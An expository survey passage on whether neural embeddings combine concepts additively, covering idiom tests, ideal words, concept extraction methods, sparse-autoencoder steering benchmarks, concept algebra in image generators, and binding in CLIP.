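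Guo and colleagues list "hot dog", phrasal verbs such as "give up", and sarcasm such as "Great job, you broke it again" as cases where addition fails, but their experiments don't test any of these. Their sentence data is unlikely to reveal such failures, because the labels describe types of request and each embedding is an average over many sentences. Detecting them requires embeddings of single phrases and an independent record of which phrases are idioms.

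Liu and Neubig collected such a record. They matched each idiom with ordinary phrases that have the same grammar and a similar frequency, pairing "devil's advocate" with "baker's town" and "school of hard knocks" with "field of social studies". The matching matters because in earlier collections the more frequent phrases also tended to be less idiomatic, so a model that was only sensitive to frequency could look sensitive to meaning. Three people then rated about 1,000 phrases from 1 (the meaning doesn't come from the parts) to 3 (it comes entirely from the parts).

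The models' reconstruction errors were only weakly related to these ratings. The correlation between how well the formula predicted a phrase and how compositional people found it was highest for RoBERTa, at 0.19, and close to zero for several other models. Given an idiom and its ordinary counterpart, the best model had the larger error on the idiom 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Nagar and colleagues found similar results with newer models. The correlation between their similarity scores and people's ratings of how predictable a compound is from its parts was 0.28 for Google's model, 0.23 for OpenAI's, 0.22 for Mistral's and −0.11 for BERT. Even a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation, though Nagar and colleagues take the positive correlations as confirmation that the models agree with human judgement.

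Weak correlations could mean that the models fail to represent idioms as units, or that they represent them well but other influences, such as length and spelling, dominate the error. Another of Liu and Neubig's tests supports the first explanation, at least for the older models. They took phrases in which people thought one part contributed more to the meaning, and checked whether the phrase's embedding was closer to that part. The best model agreed with people 53% of the time, and most did worse than chance. For example, noble gas is a kind of gas, but RoBERTa's embedding of "noble gas" was closer to "noble". It made similar errors on "grandfather clock" and "ballpark estimate".

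## Can a model's representations be broken down into readable concept vectors?

Researchers can often rewrite an embedding as an approximate sum of vectors that people can name, such as "rainy" plus "morning". These sums help researchers classify and search images and find out what a dataset contains. It is less clear whether the model uses these vectors. In a 2025 benchmark on language models, concept vectors from sparse autoencoders did worse than a plain difference of two averages, both at detecting concepts and at steering the model to write about them. Defenders of sparse autoencoders have since reported much better steering by choosing the vectors more carefully.

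### Ideal words

If every combination of some concepts has an embedding, averaging is enough to find the concept vectors. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, call the results ideal words. For combinations of weather and time of day, they approximate each embedding as

u(weather, time) ≈ u₀ + u(weather) + u(time),

where u₀ is the mean of all the embeddings. The weather vectors must sum to zero, and so must the time vectors. This makes the ideal words unique, but also relative. "Rainy" stands for the difference between rainy weather and the average of the options considered.

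Here are some invented embeddings for {rainy, sunny} × {morning, evening}:

| | morning | evening | average |
|---|---|---|---|
| rainy | (1, 5) | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| sunny | (5, 7) | (9, 3) | (7, 5) |
| average | (3, 6) | (5, 2) | (4, 4) |

The overall mean u₀ is (4, 4). Subtracting it from the average of each row and column gives the ideal words:

- rainy = (1, 3) − (4, 4) = (−3, −1)
- sunny = (7, 5) − (4, 4) = (3, 1)
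- morning = (3, 6) − (4, 4) = (−1, 2)
- evening = (5, 2) − (4, 4) = (1, −2)

The sum for a rainy morning is (4, 4) + (−3, −1) + (−1, 2) = (0, 5), while the true embedding is (1, 5). The other three sums are also off by 1 in the first entry. This difference is the interaction between weather and time, the same quantity that was zero for a perfect parallelogram of king, queen, man and woman. Trager and colleagues prove that no other additive approximation has a smaller total squared error.

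An ideal word usually differs from the embedding of the actual word, because it depends on how the word behaves in combinations. For example, Trager and colleagues found that "house" influences the meaning of "green" when the image generator Stable Diffusion receives the prompt "a photo of a green house". They then computed ideal words from phrases combining five colours with four objects. The sum u₀ + green + house produced a house that was green in colour, since that is what "green" means next to most objects. This is useful for generating a green-coloured house, but it loses the "greenhouse" meaning that the original embedding had captured.

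### Classifying and finding images

The main tests used CLIP, an OpenAI model that embeds images and text in the same space. Training brings each image close to its caption, so a program can classify an image by finding the nearest candidate caption.

The MIT-States dataset labels each image with one of 115 attributes and one of 245 objects, which makes 28,175 possible captions. Ideal words reduce these to 360 vectors. The dot product of an image with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the program can pick the best attribute and the best object separately. The researchers compared three kinds of text vector, on this dataset and on UT Zappos, a collection of shoe photographs:

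| Dataset | Text vectors | Both correct | Attribute correct | Object correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | Full captions | 7.7% | 16.2% | 47.8% |
| MIT-States | Real words | 10.0% | 19.3% | 49.3% |
| MIT-States | Ideal words | 11.5% | 21.4% | 50.8% |
| UT Zappos | Full captions | 12.4% | 17.1% | 55.7% |
| UT Zappos | Real words | 8.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% |
| UT Zappos | Ideal words | 10.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

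"Real words" are the embeddings of captions that mention only the attribute or only the object. Ideal words always did better than real words. On MIT-States, they even beat the full captions they approximate, perhaps because averaging removes the quirks of individual captions. On the shoe dataset, they did worse than the full captions for pairs and slightly worse for objects.

Good classification doesn't require embeddings to be close to additive. Suppose that the best attribute for an image is the same whichever object we assume, and the best object is the same whichever attribute we assume. Trager and colleagues prove that ideal words then choose the same pair as the full captions, however large the interactions are. (The condition must have failed for some images here, or the two methods would have had equal scores.)

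A retrieval experiment relied on subtraction. The task was to find a photograph of a particular item of clothing in a described setting, given five example pictures of the item. For a query about someone wearing a particular shirt on a couch, the researchers computed

text embedding of "a person wearing a shirt sitting on a couch" − mean embedding of images of shirts + mean embedding of images of this shirt.

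The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 100 points if the right picture comes first, 50 if it comes second, 25 if it comes fourth, and so on. The text alone scored 17.6. A method called PALAVRA, which trains a new token for each item, scored 28.4, and the formula scored 37.0 without any training. When the researchers left out the subtraction, the score was only 22.1. CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in different parts of the space, so adding an image vector to a text vector also adds whatever is common to all images. Subtracting the average shirt picture removes this common part. (Trager and colleagues also used ideal words to reduce bias, which a later section covers.)

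### Finding concepts without labels

Ideal words require a list of concepts in advance. Unsupervised methods look for concept vectors in the embeddings alone, and people name the vectors afterwards by looking at the items that match them best. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, asked whether vectors found this way can be added together. They call the representation R of two concepts compositional if

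R(white and small) = a R(white) + b R(small)

for some positive weights a and b.

One way to look for concept vectors is principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which a set of embeddings varies most. Applied to CLIP embeddings of bird photographs, it produced one vector whose best matches were white birds and another whose best matches were small birds. But the best matches for the sum of the two vectors were not small white birds.

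A vector can separate white birds from other birds and still point partly in an irrelevant direction. The irrelevant part may be harmless when we use the vector alone, but may cause errors when we add a second vector. On a dataset of coloured shapes, Stein and colleagues found that one method's vectors were good at telling images with a concept from images without it (an average score of 0.907, where 0.5 is chance) but combined poorly.

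To study the properties of vectors that combine well, the researchers averaged the embeddings of all the images that shared a label, such as red or sphere. After they subtracted the overall mean, the colour vectors were roughly perpendicular to the shape vectors but not to one another. This second result follows from subtracting the mean. With three equally common colours, for example, the subtraction makes the colour vectors sum to zero, so they can't all be perpendicular to one another unless they are all zero.

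Their method, Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE), looks for vectors with this arrangement. It finds all the values of one attribute, such as the colours, before moving on to the next:

1. Choose a random subspace with a small number of dimensions and project all the embeddings onto it.
2. Sort the projected embeddings into a fixed number of clusters by direction. The centre of each cluster is a candidate concept.
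3. Adjust the subspace slightly so that the clusters become tighter and further apart, while keeping their centres consistent with the averages of the same items in the full space.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result stops changing.
5. Subtract each embedding's projection onto the subspace, and start again with what remains.

Step 5 makes the vectors for different attributes perpendicular. Stein and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the vectors for concepts that combine are nearly perpendicular with high probability, but the proof treats the embeddings of combinations as random vectors. In general, vectors don't have to be perpendicular to be added. If most small birds in a collection are also white, the average vectors for "small" and "white" will partly align, and making them perpendicular may distort both.

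The researchers compared CCE with other methods on single coloured shapes, on birds of three colours and three sizes, and on true and false statements about three topics. The image embeddings came from CLIP and the text embeddings from Llama-2 13B Chat. The first three columns of numbers give the average cosine similarity between the vectors found and the averages of the labelled items. The last three show how well a linear formula can predict a combination from an item's similarity to the separate concepts, where 1 is a perfect score.

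| Method | Cosine: shapes | Cosine: birds | Cosine: statements | Prediction: shapes | Prediction: birds | Prediction: statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCE | 0.992 | 0.770 | 0.804 | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| Principal components | 0.580 | 0.503 | 0.459 | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| K-means clustering | 0.728 | 0.719 | 0.648 | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.745 | 0.661 | 0.686 | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 |
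| Random vectors | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.024 | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |
| Averages of labelled items | – | – | – | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |

CCE's vectors were always the closest to the labelled averages, and on the shapes they matched almost exactly. CCE also had the lowest error when rebuilding embeddings from their concepts, though its lead on real data was small (0.459 for the birds, against 0.472 for principal components and 0.545 for random vectors). But principal components did slightly better at predicting combinations of concepts in the bird photographs, even though the failure with small white birds came from the same collection. This may be because the prediction test learns the best weights for each combination, while the example with small white birds just adds the two vectors.

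Without labels, CCE also found a concept for birds held in someone's hands, which the dataset doesn't record. Adding its vector to the one for white birds gave white birds in hands. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't handle combinations like "hot dog", and that naming many vectors by hand takes a lot of work.

### Describing an image with a dictionary

Naming is easier if the dictionary consists of words from the start. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, took the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large set of image captions, after removing near-duplicates, and embedded them with CLIP. SpLiCE then describes an image embedding z as a sum of a few of these vectors. It looks for weights w that minimise

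‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σ wᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0,

where the columns of C are the word vectors. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises large weights, which has the effect of setting most of them to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer words. In practice the descriptions contained 5 to 20 words. As *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) points out, the dictionary is fixed, while related methods learn theirs from data, as sparse autoencoders do.

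SpLiCE doesn't allow negative weights, because it is hard to say what the opposite of a tiger is. Even real opposites, such as day and night, are not negatives of each other in CLIP. SpLiCE also subtracts the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average word embedding from each word embedding, for the same reason that subtraction helped with the shirts.

The descriptions can be informative. SpLiCE described curly-coated retrievers as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". It associated monarch butterflies with "lilac flowers", and Bhalla and colleagues found purple flowers in nearly half the butterfly pictures in the validation set. In a widely used set of small images, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". At least 70 of the class's 600 images showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

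Bhalla and colleagues tested whether image embeddings add up in CLIP. They placed one picture in the top left quarter of a blank image and another in the bottom right, then fitted the embedding of the result as a weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings. The weights were close to a half (0.48 and 0.45 for pictures from ImageNet), and the cosine between the sum and the true embedding was 0.76. They take this as preliminary evidence that CLIP is linear. But CLIP's image embeddings lie in a cone, so even unrelated images have embeddings that point in somewhat similar directions, and without a baseline it is hard to tell how much of the 0.76 comes from addition.

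SpLiCE's reconstructions keep much of CLIP's accuracy at classifying images, far more than reconstructions from 15,000 random vectors. Yet their cosine similarity to the original embeddings is often no higher than that of the random reconstructions. Bhalla and colleagues think CLIP also encodes non-semantic information that words can't capture. This can't be the whole explanation, because the dictionary also lacked useful words. Adding the names of the ImageNet classes, many of which are species such as the red-breasted merganser, improved performance significantly.

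With 15,000 vectors in 512 dimensions, there are also many ways to approximate the same embedding. "Poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog" describe the dog well, but CLIP doesn't necessarily build its embedding of the dog from those three parts.

Editing a description is a stricter test than reading it. The researchers set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in the descriptions of photographs of faces. CLIP's accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while its accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%, so the edit removed mostly the right information. However, the classifier worked on SpLiCE's reconstruction in both cases, so the experiment shows that the description can be edited cleanly but is weaker evidence of how CLIP's own embedding represents glasses.

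### Detecting a concept and steering with it

In a language model, researchers can test a concept vector more directly by adding it to the activations while the model is writing. If the vector is named "baseball" and the model starts writing about baseball, the vector affects the output in the way its name predicts. This is called steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared a dozen methods of detecting concepts and steering with them, using Google's models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 500 concepts at each of four layers from an existing list of descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. (A feature here is one entry in the autoencoder's dictionary.)

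The simplest way to make a vector is to take a difference of means:

v = mean activation on texts with the concept − mean activation on texts without it.

For each concept, the vector v was the average activation over 72 texts with the concept minus the average over 72 texts without it. This is like subtracting man from king, but with averages over many texts instead of single words. One can detect the concept by taking the dot product of v with a new activation, and steer the model by adding αv to its activations, where α controls the strength.

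A score for detection is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. AxBench combines the three ratings with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. Ratings of 1, 1 and 2 give 3 / (1 + 1 + ½) = 1.2. These are the averages over both models:

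| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| One vector trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
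| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Difference of means beat the autoencoders on both tasks, but most of the gap on detection came from choosing the wrong feature. When the researchers picked the feature that best separated the labelled texts, the autoencoder's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the autoencoders usually contained a feature that could detect the concept, but it was often not the one described as standing for that concept. The descriptions came from an automatic procedure that, according to Wu and colleagues, tends to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas.

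The detection test may also favour methods that learn from the labelled texts. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with each concept, while the Gemma model being tested wrote the ordinary texts without it. A difference of means can therefore capture differences between the two models' writing as well as the concept. Wu and colleagues added harder examples to the test set, in which GPT-4o-mini used related words in a different sense. But a program that only counted words still scored 0.914, and they say it exploits statistical biases in text generated by language models.

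The methods rank differently on steering. The linear classifier was almost the best at detection but one of the worst at steering. The autoencoder features chosen for good detection steered slightly worse than those chosen by description. As in the earlier example of "cat" and "happy", the best vector for reading a concept can differ from the one that stores it, so a high detection score doesn't guarantee good steering.

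Prompting did best by a wide margin, and even the difference of means scored only 0.239 out of 2. Stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions. But a single direction can still steer well. ReFT-r1 also adds one vector per concept, and at one layer of the smaller model it scored 0.633, compared with 0.698 for prompting. ReFT-r1 trains each vector both to detect the concept and to produce the right text.

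### In defence of sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated autoencoders because their features had poor descriptions. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Run the posts through Gemma-2-9B and record how often each feature is active in each post.
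2. For each feature and tag, measure how well the feature's activity predicts which posts have the tag.
3. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts, and features that score poorly on a measure of their effect on the model's output.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

To steer, they set the chosen feature's coefficient to a fixed value and leave everything else alone, including the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If the feature's coefficient was z and its dictionary vector is d, the new activation is

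x + (α − z)d,

so this is also a form of adding a concept vector, with an amount that varies from token to token.

On several forums, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on this model and autoencoders averaged about 0.17. Prompting still did better than the selected features. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their old descriptions, the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from an unrelated difference in the experiment. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their old descriptions.

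The comparison is uneven, however, because AxBench sampled its concepts from the whole list of descriptions, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the pairs that fitted best. The tags were also easier concepts, since prompting scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen compared their features with AxBench's published scores for LoRA and other methods, which came from different concepts and layers. A fair test of autoencoders against difference of means would require making both kinds of vector for the same tags.

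The two papers also disagree about how AxBench set steering strength. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used a single strength for all features, whereas they chose one for each feature. According to Wu and colleagues, AxBench already used the best of 14 strengths for each concept. If so, the choice of strength can't explain much of the improvement.

Jørgensen and Hansen's most interesting result for interpretation is that leaving out the third step, which measures a feature's effect on the output, made only a modest difference to steering. Features that matched human tags mostly had the expected effect even when nobody had checked for it. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model, and recommend it more for confirming what a feature means than for practical use. They also think prompting is a somewhat unfair comparison, because the model was trained to follow instructions.

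Other evidence about autoencoders is also mixed. Wu and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which autoencoders gave the best available trade-off for stopping a model from using regular expressions in code. But Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose showed that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. This makes it hard to treat any one autoencoder's features as the model's own list of concepts, even if many of those features have the effects their names suggest.

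### Combining two concepts

Both of these studies steer with one concept at a time. Adding two steering vectors that point in similar directions makes both concepts stronger than intended. For example, if a and b have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding both with strength 4 raises the dot product with each by 4 + 4 × 0.3 = 5.2. Perpendicular vectors avoid this problem, but adding both still moves the activation √2 times as far as adding either alone. Since larger steps made models worse at following instructions in AxBench, combining even perpendicular vectors probably does too.

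There is more direct evidence from image generators. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, studied Stable Diffusion, which starts with random noise and turns it into an image in many small steps. At each step, the network estimates a vector called the score, which gives the change that would most quickly make the image more probable for the prompt x:

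s(x) = ∇ log p(image | x).

If the subject and the style each determine their own part of the image, the probability is a product of a factor for each. The logarithm again turns the product into a sum, so the score is a subject vector plus a style vector, plus a term that depends on neither.

One way to combine a subject with a style is to add the scores for two prompts. But a style prompt also affects the subject. Suppose the first entry of a score represents subject and the second represents style. "A nuclear power plant" might have the score (3, 1), and "Baroque painting" might have (−2, 4), because Baroque paintings seldom show power plants. The sum is (1, 5), so the subject entry drops from 3 to 1 and little of the power plant remains.

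Concept algebra replaces only the style part:

s(edited) = (I − P) s(original) + P s(new),

where P projects onto the directions for style and I − P keeps everything else. In the example, this gives (3, 4). To find the directions for a concept, the researchers subtract the scores of prompts that should differ only in that concept. "A woman" minus "a man" gives the direction for sex, and a concept with more values needs more prompts. The score depends on the unfinished image, so the program has to recompute these directions at every step. There is no fixed vector for "Baroque" that one could store and reuse.

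Wang and colleagues tested 49 unlikely combinations of subject and style, and ten people judged which method's results showed both best. They chose concept algebra 48% of the time, adding the scores 16% of the time, and an ordinary prompt also 16% of the time. They rejected all three in the remaining 20%.

The method can also give a concept a value between its usual ones. Replacing the sex part of an image's score with the average of the scores for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse" produced androgynous figures. The prompt "a portrait of a mathematician" almost always produced a man, but when Wang and colleagues replaced the sex part with that of "person", they got both men and women.

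The separation fails when one concept looks different depending on another. Male deer have antlers and male humans don't, so no visual feature identifies a subject as male regardless of species. Concept algebra failed when Wang and colleagues tried it on sex in deer and humans, as their theory predicts.

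## What can a sum of concepts not express?

A sum of concept vectors can't express who does what to whom. Duck + capybara equals capybara + duck, so a scene with a duck sitting on a capybara gets the same vector as a scene with the capybara on top. Adding a vector for "sitting on" doesn't help, because it adds the same vector to both sums. A sum also can't express which object has which property. Red + cube + blue + sphere is the same whether the cube or the sphere is red. Representing which property or role belongs to which object is called binding.

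In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are inherently limited in expressing such relations, and researchers have proposed many ways around the limit. Wattenberg and Viégas survey these proposals under the name "relational composition". They also warn that some of these mechanisms, if real networks use them, would cause methods for finding concept vectors to give misleading results. Researchers now have good evidence that language models bind concepts, and some evidence of how, but the warnings remain largely untested.

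### A matrix for each role

One remedy is to multiply each vector by a matrix that stands for its role before adding. The ordered pair (x, y) becomes

r = Ax + By,

where A and B are fixed matrices. For example, let duck = (1, 0, 0, 0) and capybara = (0, 1, 0, 0). Let A, for the animal on top, leave a vector unchanged, and let B, for the animal underneath, move every entry two places to the right, wrapping around at the end. Then

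- duck on capybara = (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1)
- capybara on duck = (0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0).

We test whether concept i is on top by taking the dot product of r with Avᵢ, and whether it is underneath by taking the dot product of r with Bvᵢ. In the first scene, the duck scores 1 for being on top and 0 for being underneath.

This also works approximately when the concept vectors are only nearly perpendicular. If A and B are random orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths and angles, the vectors Avᵢ will be nearly perpendicular to the vectors Bvᵢ. But interference increases because twice as many vectors share the same space, and it increases further with longer lists.

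The formula extends to x + A₁y₁ + A₂y₂ + …, where each matrix acts as a slot for storing one more item. An attention layer in a transformer does something similar, because each head multiplies information from other tokens by a matrix and adds the result to the current token's vector. The resemblance isn't exact, because the matrices of real heads have low rank, there are nonlinear steps in between, and different heads may not write in nearly perpendicular directions.

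Role matrices can also represent a tree, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence. If a node has left child c₁ and right child c₂, its vector is M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, and we repeat this at each level. Since M₁M₂ usually differs from M₂M₁, the left child of a right child gets a different matrix from the right child of a left child.

Even with role matrices, a sum can lose information about which concepts are paired. Suppose one vector describes a duck on a capybara and a frog on a turtle. Adding the two pairs gives A(duck + frog) + B(capybara + turtle), which is also the vector for a duck on the turtle and a frog on the capybara. Avoiding this requires either separate matrices for the second pair or a method that multiplies the concepts together.

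### Relations between tokens

A transformer has a vector for every token, so it doesn't have to fit a whole relation into one vector. It can also represent the relation by how two tokens' vectors compare. In a proposal that Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton made in 2001, a relation holds between tokens i and j when

tᵢ ≈ Atⱼ + b,

where the matrix A and the vector b depend only on the relation. To check for the relation, we apply A and b to the second token's vector and see whether the result is close to the first. Difference vectors are the special case in which A changes nothing, as in Athens ≈ Greece + b.

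Allowing other matrices fixes several of the failures from earlier sections. If A discards the directions in which Chicago and Springfield differ, it can take both to Illinois even though they are different points. A reflection can take "possible" to "impossible" and back, and a rotation can take each day of the week to the next. Evan Hernandez and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models seem to represent some relations between entities in roughly this way.

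Comparing tokens may also reveal grammar. For the middle layers of BERT, there is a matrix M for which the squared distance ‖Mtᵢ − Mtⱼ‖² approximates the number of steps between words i and j in the sentence's parse tree.

Wattenberg and Viégas take two more ideas from ordinary programming. A pointer stores the location of a piece of data instead of the data itself. If pⱼ is the vector for position j, the token vector

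tᵢ + Apⱼ

contains a reference to token j. A later layer can read the position back and then fetch whatever is stored there. The other idea is the shared identifier, familiar from databases, where two records belong together if they carry the same ID. In a transformer, two tokens would be bound if

A_id t₁ ≈ A_id t₂,

where A_id extracts the part of each vector that serves as the ID. Neither token's vector has to say what its partner is. The pairing becomes apparent only when something compares the two.

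### Multiplying concepts together

An older family of proposals, called vector symbolic architectures, binds two vectors by a kind of multiplication. The basic version is Paul Smolensky's outer product from 1990,

r = xyᵀ,

a table whose entry in row i and column j is xᵢyⱼ. Swapping x and y flips the table across its diagonal, so the order is preserved. If we know y, multiplying the table by it recovers x up to a scale factor:

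ry = xyᵀy = ‖y‖²x.

A sum of outer products preserves which vectors were paired with each other, unlike the sum of role matrices. For example, if the animals' vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, multiplying the matrix duck·capybaraᵀ + frog·turtleᵀ by the capybara vector gives exactly the duck vector.

For vectors with 4,096 entries, the table has nearly 17 million, so most later work compresses it back to the original length and accepts some error when reading it. One common compression is circular convolution, in which entry k of the result is the sum of xᵢyⱼ over all i and j that add up to k (wrapping around at the end). It gives the same result for (x, y) as for (y, x), so it loses the order again. The usual solution is to bind each item to a vector for its role, such as "top" or "bottom", and add the results.

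Binary codes use vectors of zeros and ones. To bind x and y, rearrange the entries of y by a fixed permutation P and then add without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0:

r = x ⊕ P(y).

For example, let x = 1100 and y = 1010, and let P move every entry one place to the right. Then P(y) = 0101 and r = 1001. Adding P(y) to r gives 1100, which is x. Adding x to r gives 0101, and undoing the permutation gives 1010, which is y. Without the permutation, the order of x and y would not matter, and binding a vector to itself would give all zeros. The method needs extremely long vectors to store and decode information reliably.

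These schemes correspond less obviously to parts of a modern network than role matrices do to attention. The evidence that real networks use them is mixed, with some positive signs in recurrent networks.

### Echo features and dark matter

Suppose that a network does use role matrices, and that a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on its activations to find the concept vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas work through an idealised case. There are m concepts with random vectors v₁, …, vₘ, and each concept is present in x with probability 1/m, independently of the others. The same is true of y. The network stores the pair as

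z = x + Ay.

The vector z is a sum of a few vectors from the list v₁, …, vₘ, Av₁, …, Avₘ. If A is random, these 2m vectors are nearly perpendicular. An autoencoder can't distinguish this from a network with 2m unrelated concepts, so a good one will find 2m vectors. But vᵢ and Avᵢ stand for the same concept in different positions. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. A list of three items would give 3m vectors, and a binary tree with eight leaves could give 8m for the leaves alone.

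With outer products, the number grows much faster. If x = Σ aᵢvᵢ and y = Σ bⱼvⱼ, and π is the operation that compresses the table to a vector, then

π(xyᵀ) = Σ aᵢbⱼ π(vᵢvⱼᵀ),

where the sum runs over all i and j. There are now up to m² vectors to find, one for each ordered pair of concepts. For 10,000 concepts, this is 100 million. Most of them would hardly ever appear. In the idealised case, a given pair turns up once in m² samples, so an autoencoder might need billions of samples to learn all the pairs. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", where both concepts may be common enough to find but the combination may not be. They call features that standard methods miss in this way dark matter. (*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses the same term for features that autoencoders miss for another reason, namely that no linear formula can read them from the activation.)

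In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found no general feature for English prepositions in a small language model, but they did find one for prepositions in scientific writing and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. One would expect this if the model multiplied a preposition vector by a context vector. But the result could also come from the autoencoder used to find the features. Its training rewards using few vectors at a time, so it may represent a frequent combination with one vector instead of two, even if the model itself just adds the two concepts.

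Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as "conjectural" and say that it is an open question whether real networks behave like the idealised ones. They suggest looking for a single matrix that maps many features to their apparent duplicates. Such a matrix would be strong evidence of echo features, and would also help to organise the long lists of features that autoencoders produce. However, a matrix for vectors with 4,096 entries can map any 4,096 linearly independent vectors to any targets. A convincing result would therefore have to involve more pairs than dimensions, or predict pairs that the researchers hadn't used to find the matrix.

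Nobody seems to have published a direct test of echo features yet. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) comes close to another of their suggestions, running autoencoders on artificial data with known structure. It describes autoencoders trained on sums of 10, 50 or 100 known features in 50 dimensions, to see whether the autoencoders' output combines predictably when several features are present. But the features occur independently and have no roles, so nothing in the data could produce an echo.

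### Predicting toxicity and reducing it

Echo features could also explain why the best vector for predicting a behaviour sometimes differs from the best vector for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate this with a hypothetical transformer layer that does nothing except add information about the previous token:

tᵢ′ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁.

Suppose toxic content has the vector v before this layer. After the layer, v means the current token is toxic and Av means the previous one was. A researcher who wants to predict whether the model will write something toxic might train a classifier on the last token of each prompt. If this token is usually a harmless word like "the", v is absent and all the useful information lies along Av. The classifier therefore learns to compute x · Av and may predict very well. A classifier trained on many different tokens would instead learn something like x · (v +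 Av).

The researcher might then try to make the model less toxic by subtracting Av from every token's vector. Whether this works depends on how later layers use the two directions. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that they calculate the toxicity of the next word as

0.9 (x · v) + 0.1 (x · Av).

If v and Av are perpendicular and have length 1, subtracting Av lowers this by only 0.1, while subtracting v lowers it by 0.9. Subtracting a vector of a given length lowers it most when that vector points along 0.9v + 0.1Av. The first classifier's vector is almost perpendicular to this direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.11. The second classifier's vector is closer, at 0.78, but still not the best choice. One would have to find the right mixture by experiment.

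Gaps like this are common, as with the linear classifiers in AxBench, but echo features aren't necessarily the cause. A classifier can also rely on something that accompanies the behaviour without causing it, such as a property of the input that the model doesn't use in choosing its output. Overlap between the vectors of different concepts, such as "cat" and "happy", can also cause a gap, even without any duplicates.

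### Does CLIP know which object is red?

CLIP embeds images and text in the same space. It is a natural model to test for binding failures because it has to compress a whole scene into one vector. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) tested it on computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. For each picture, CLIP had to choose the right caption from five.

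For pictures of one object, the wrong captions named other combinations of colour and shape. For pictures of two objects, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere, each caption still described only one object, but the wrong ones included "red sphere" and "yellow cube". A third set of pictures tested spatial relations, with captions such as "cube behind sphere" and "sphere behind cube".

The researchers also replaced CLIP's text side with simpler models that combine word vectors by a fixed rule, and trained those word vectors to match CLIP's image embeddings. These are the results on combinations that they had left out of training, where pure guessing would score 20%:

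| Text side | One object | Two objects | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 92% | 31% | 0% |
| CLIP, with further training | 79% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Sum of word vectors | 85% | 21% | 25% |
| Circular convolution | 4% | 0.3% | 25% |
| Circular convolution with role vectors | 81% | 20% | 23% |

CLIP's 31% accuracy is about what a pure sum would get. A model that knows the picture contains red, yellow, a cube and a sphere, but not how they go together, can rule out the captions that mention anything else. That leaves three captions to guess from, so the model should be right a third of the time. This fits CLIP's errors, which almost always had either the colour or the shape right.

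The scores near zero need a different explanation, because a model that can't tell the captions apart should sometimes be right by chance. In the left-out pictures for relations, the cylinder was always in front of the cube, so any consistent preference for the opposite captions would make every answer wrong. CLIP scored 27% on the other arrangements. The models with further training probably learned to avoid captions that had never been correct in training.

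The failure of the role vectors is the most interesting, because they can represent order in principle. Lewis and colleagues suspect that this model had too few adjustable numbers. They conclude that CLIP represents an image as a bag of concepts. But their test depends on matching text to images, and a failure to match doesn't show whether the text embedding or the image embedding lacks the information.

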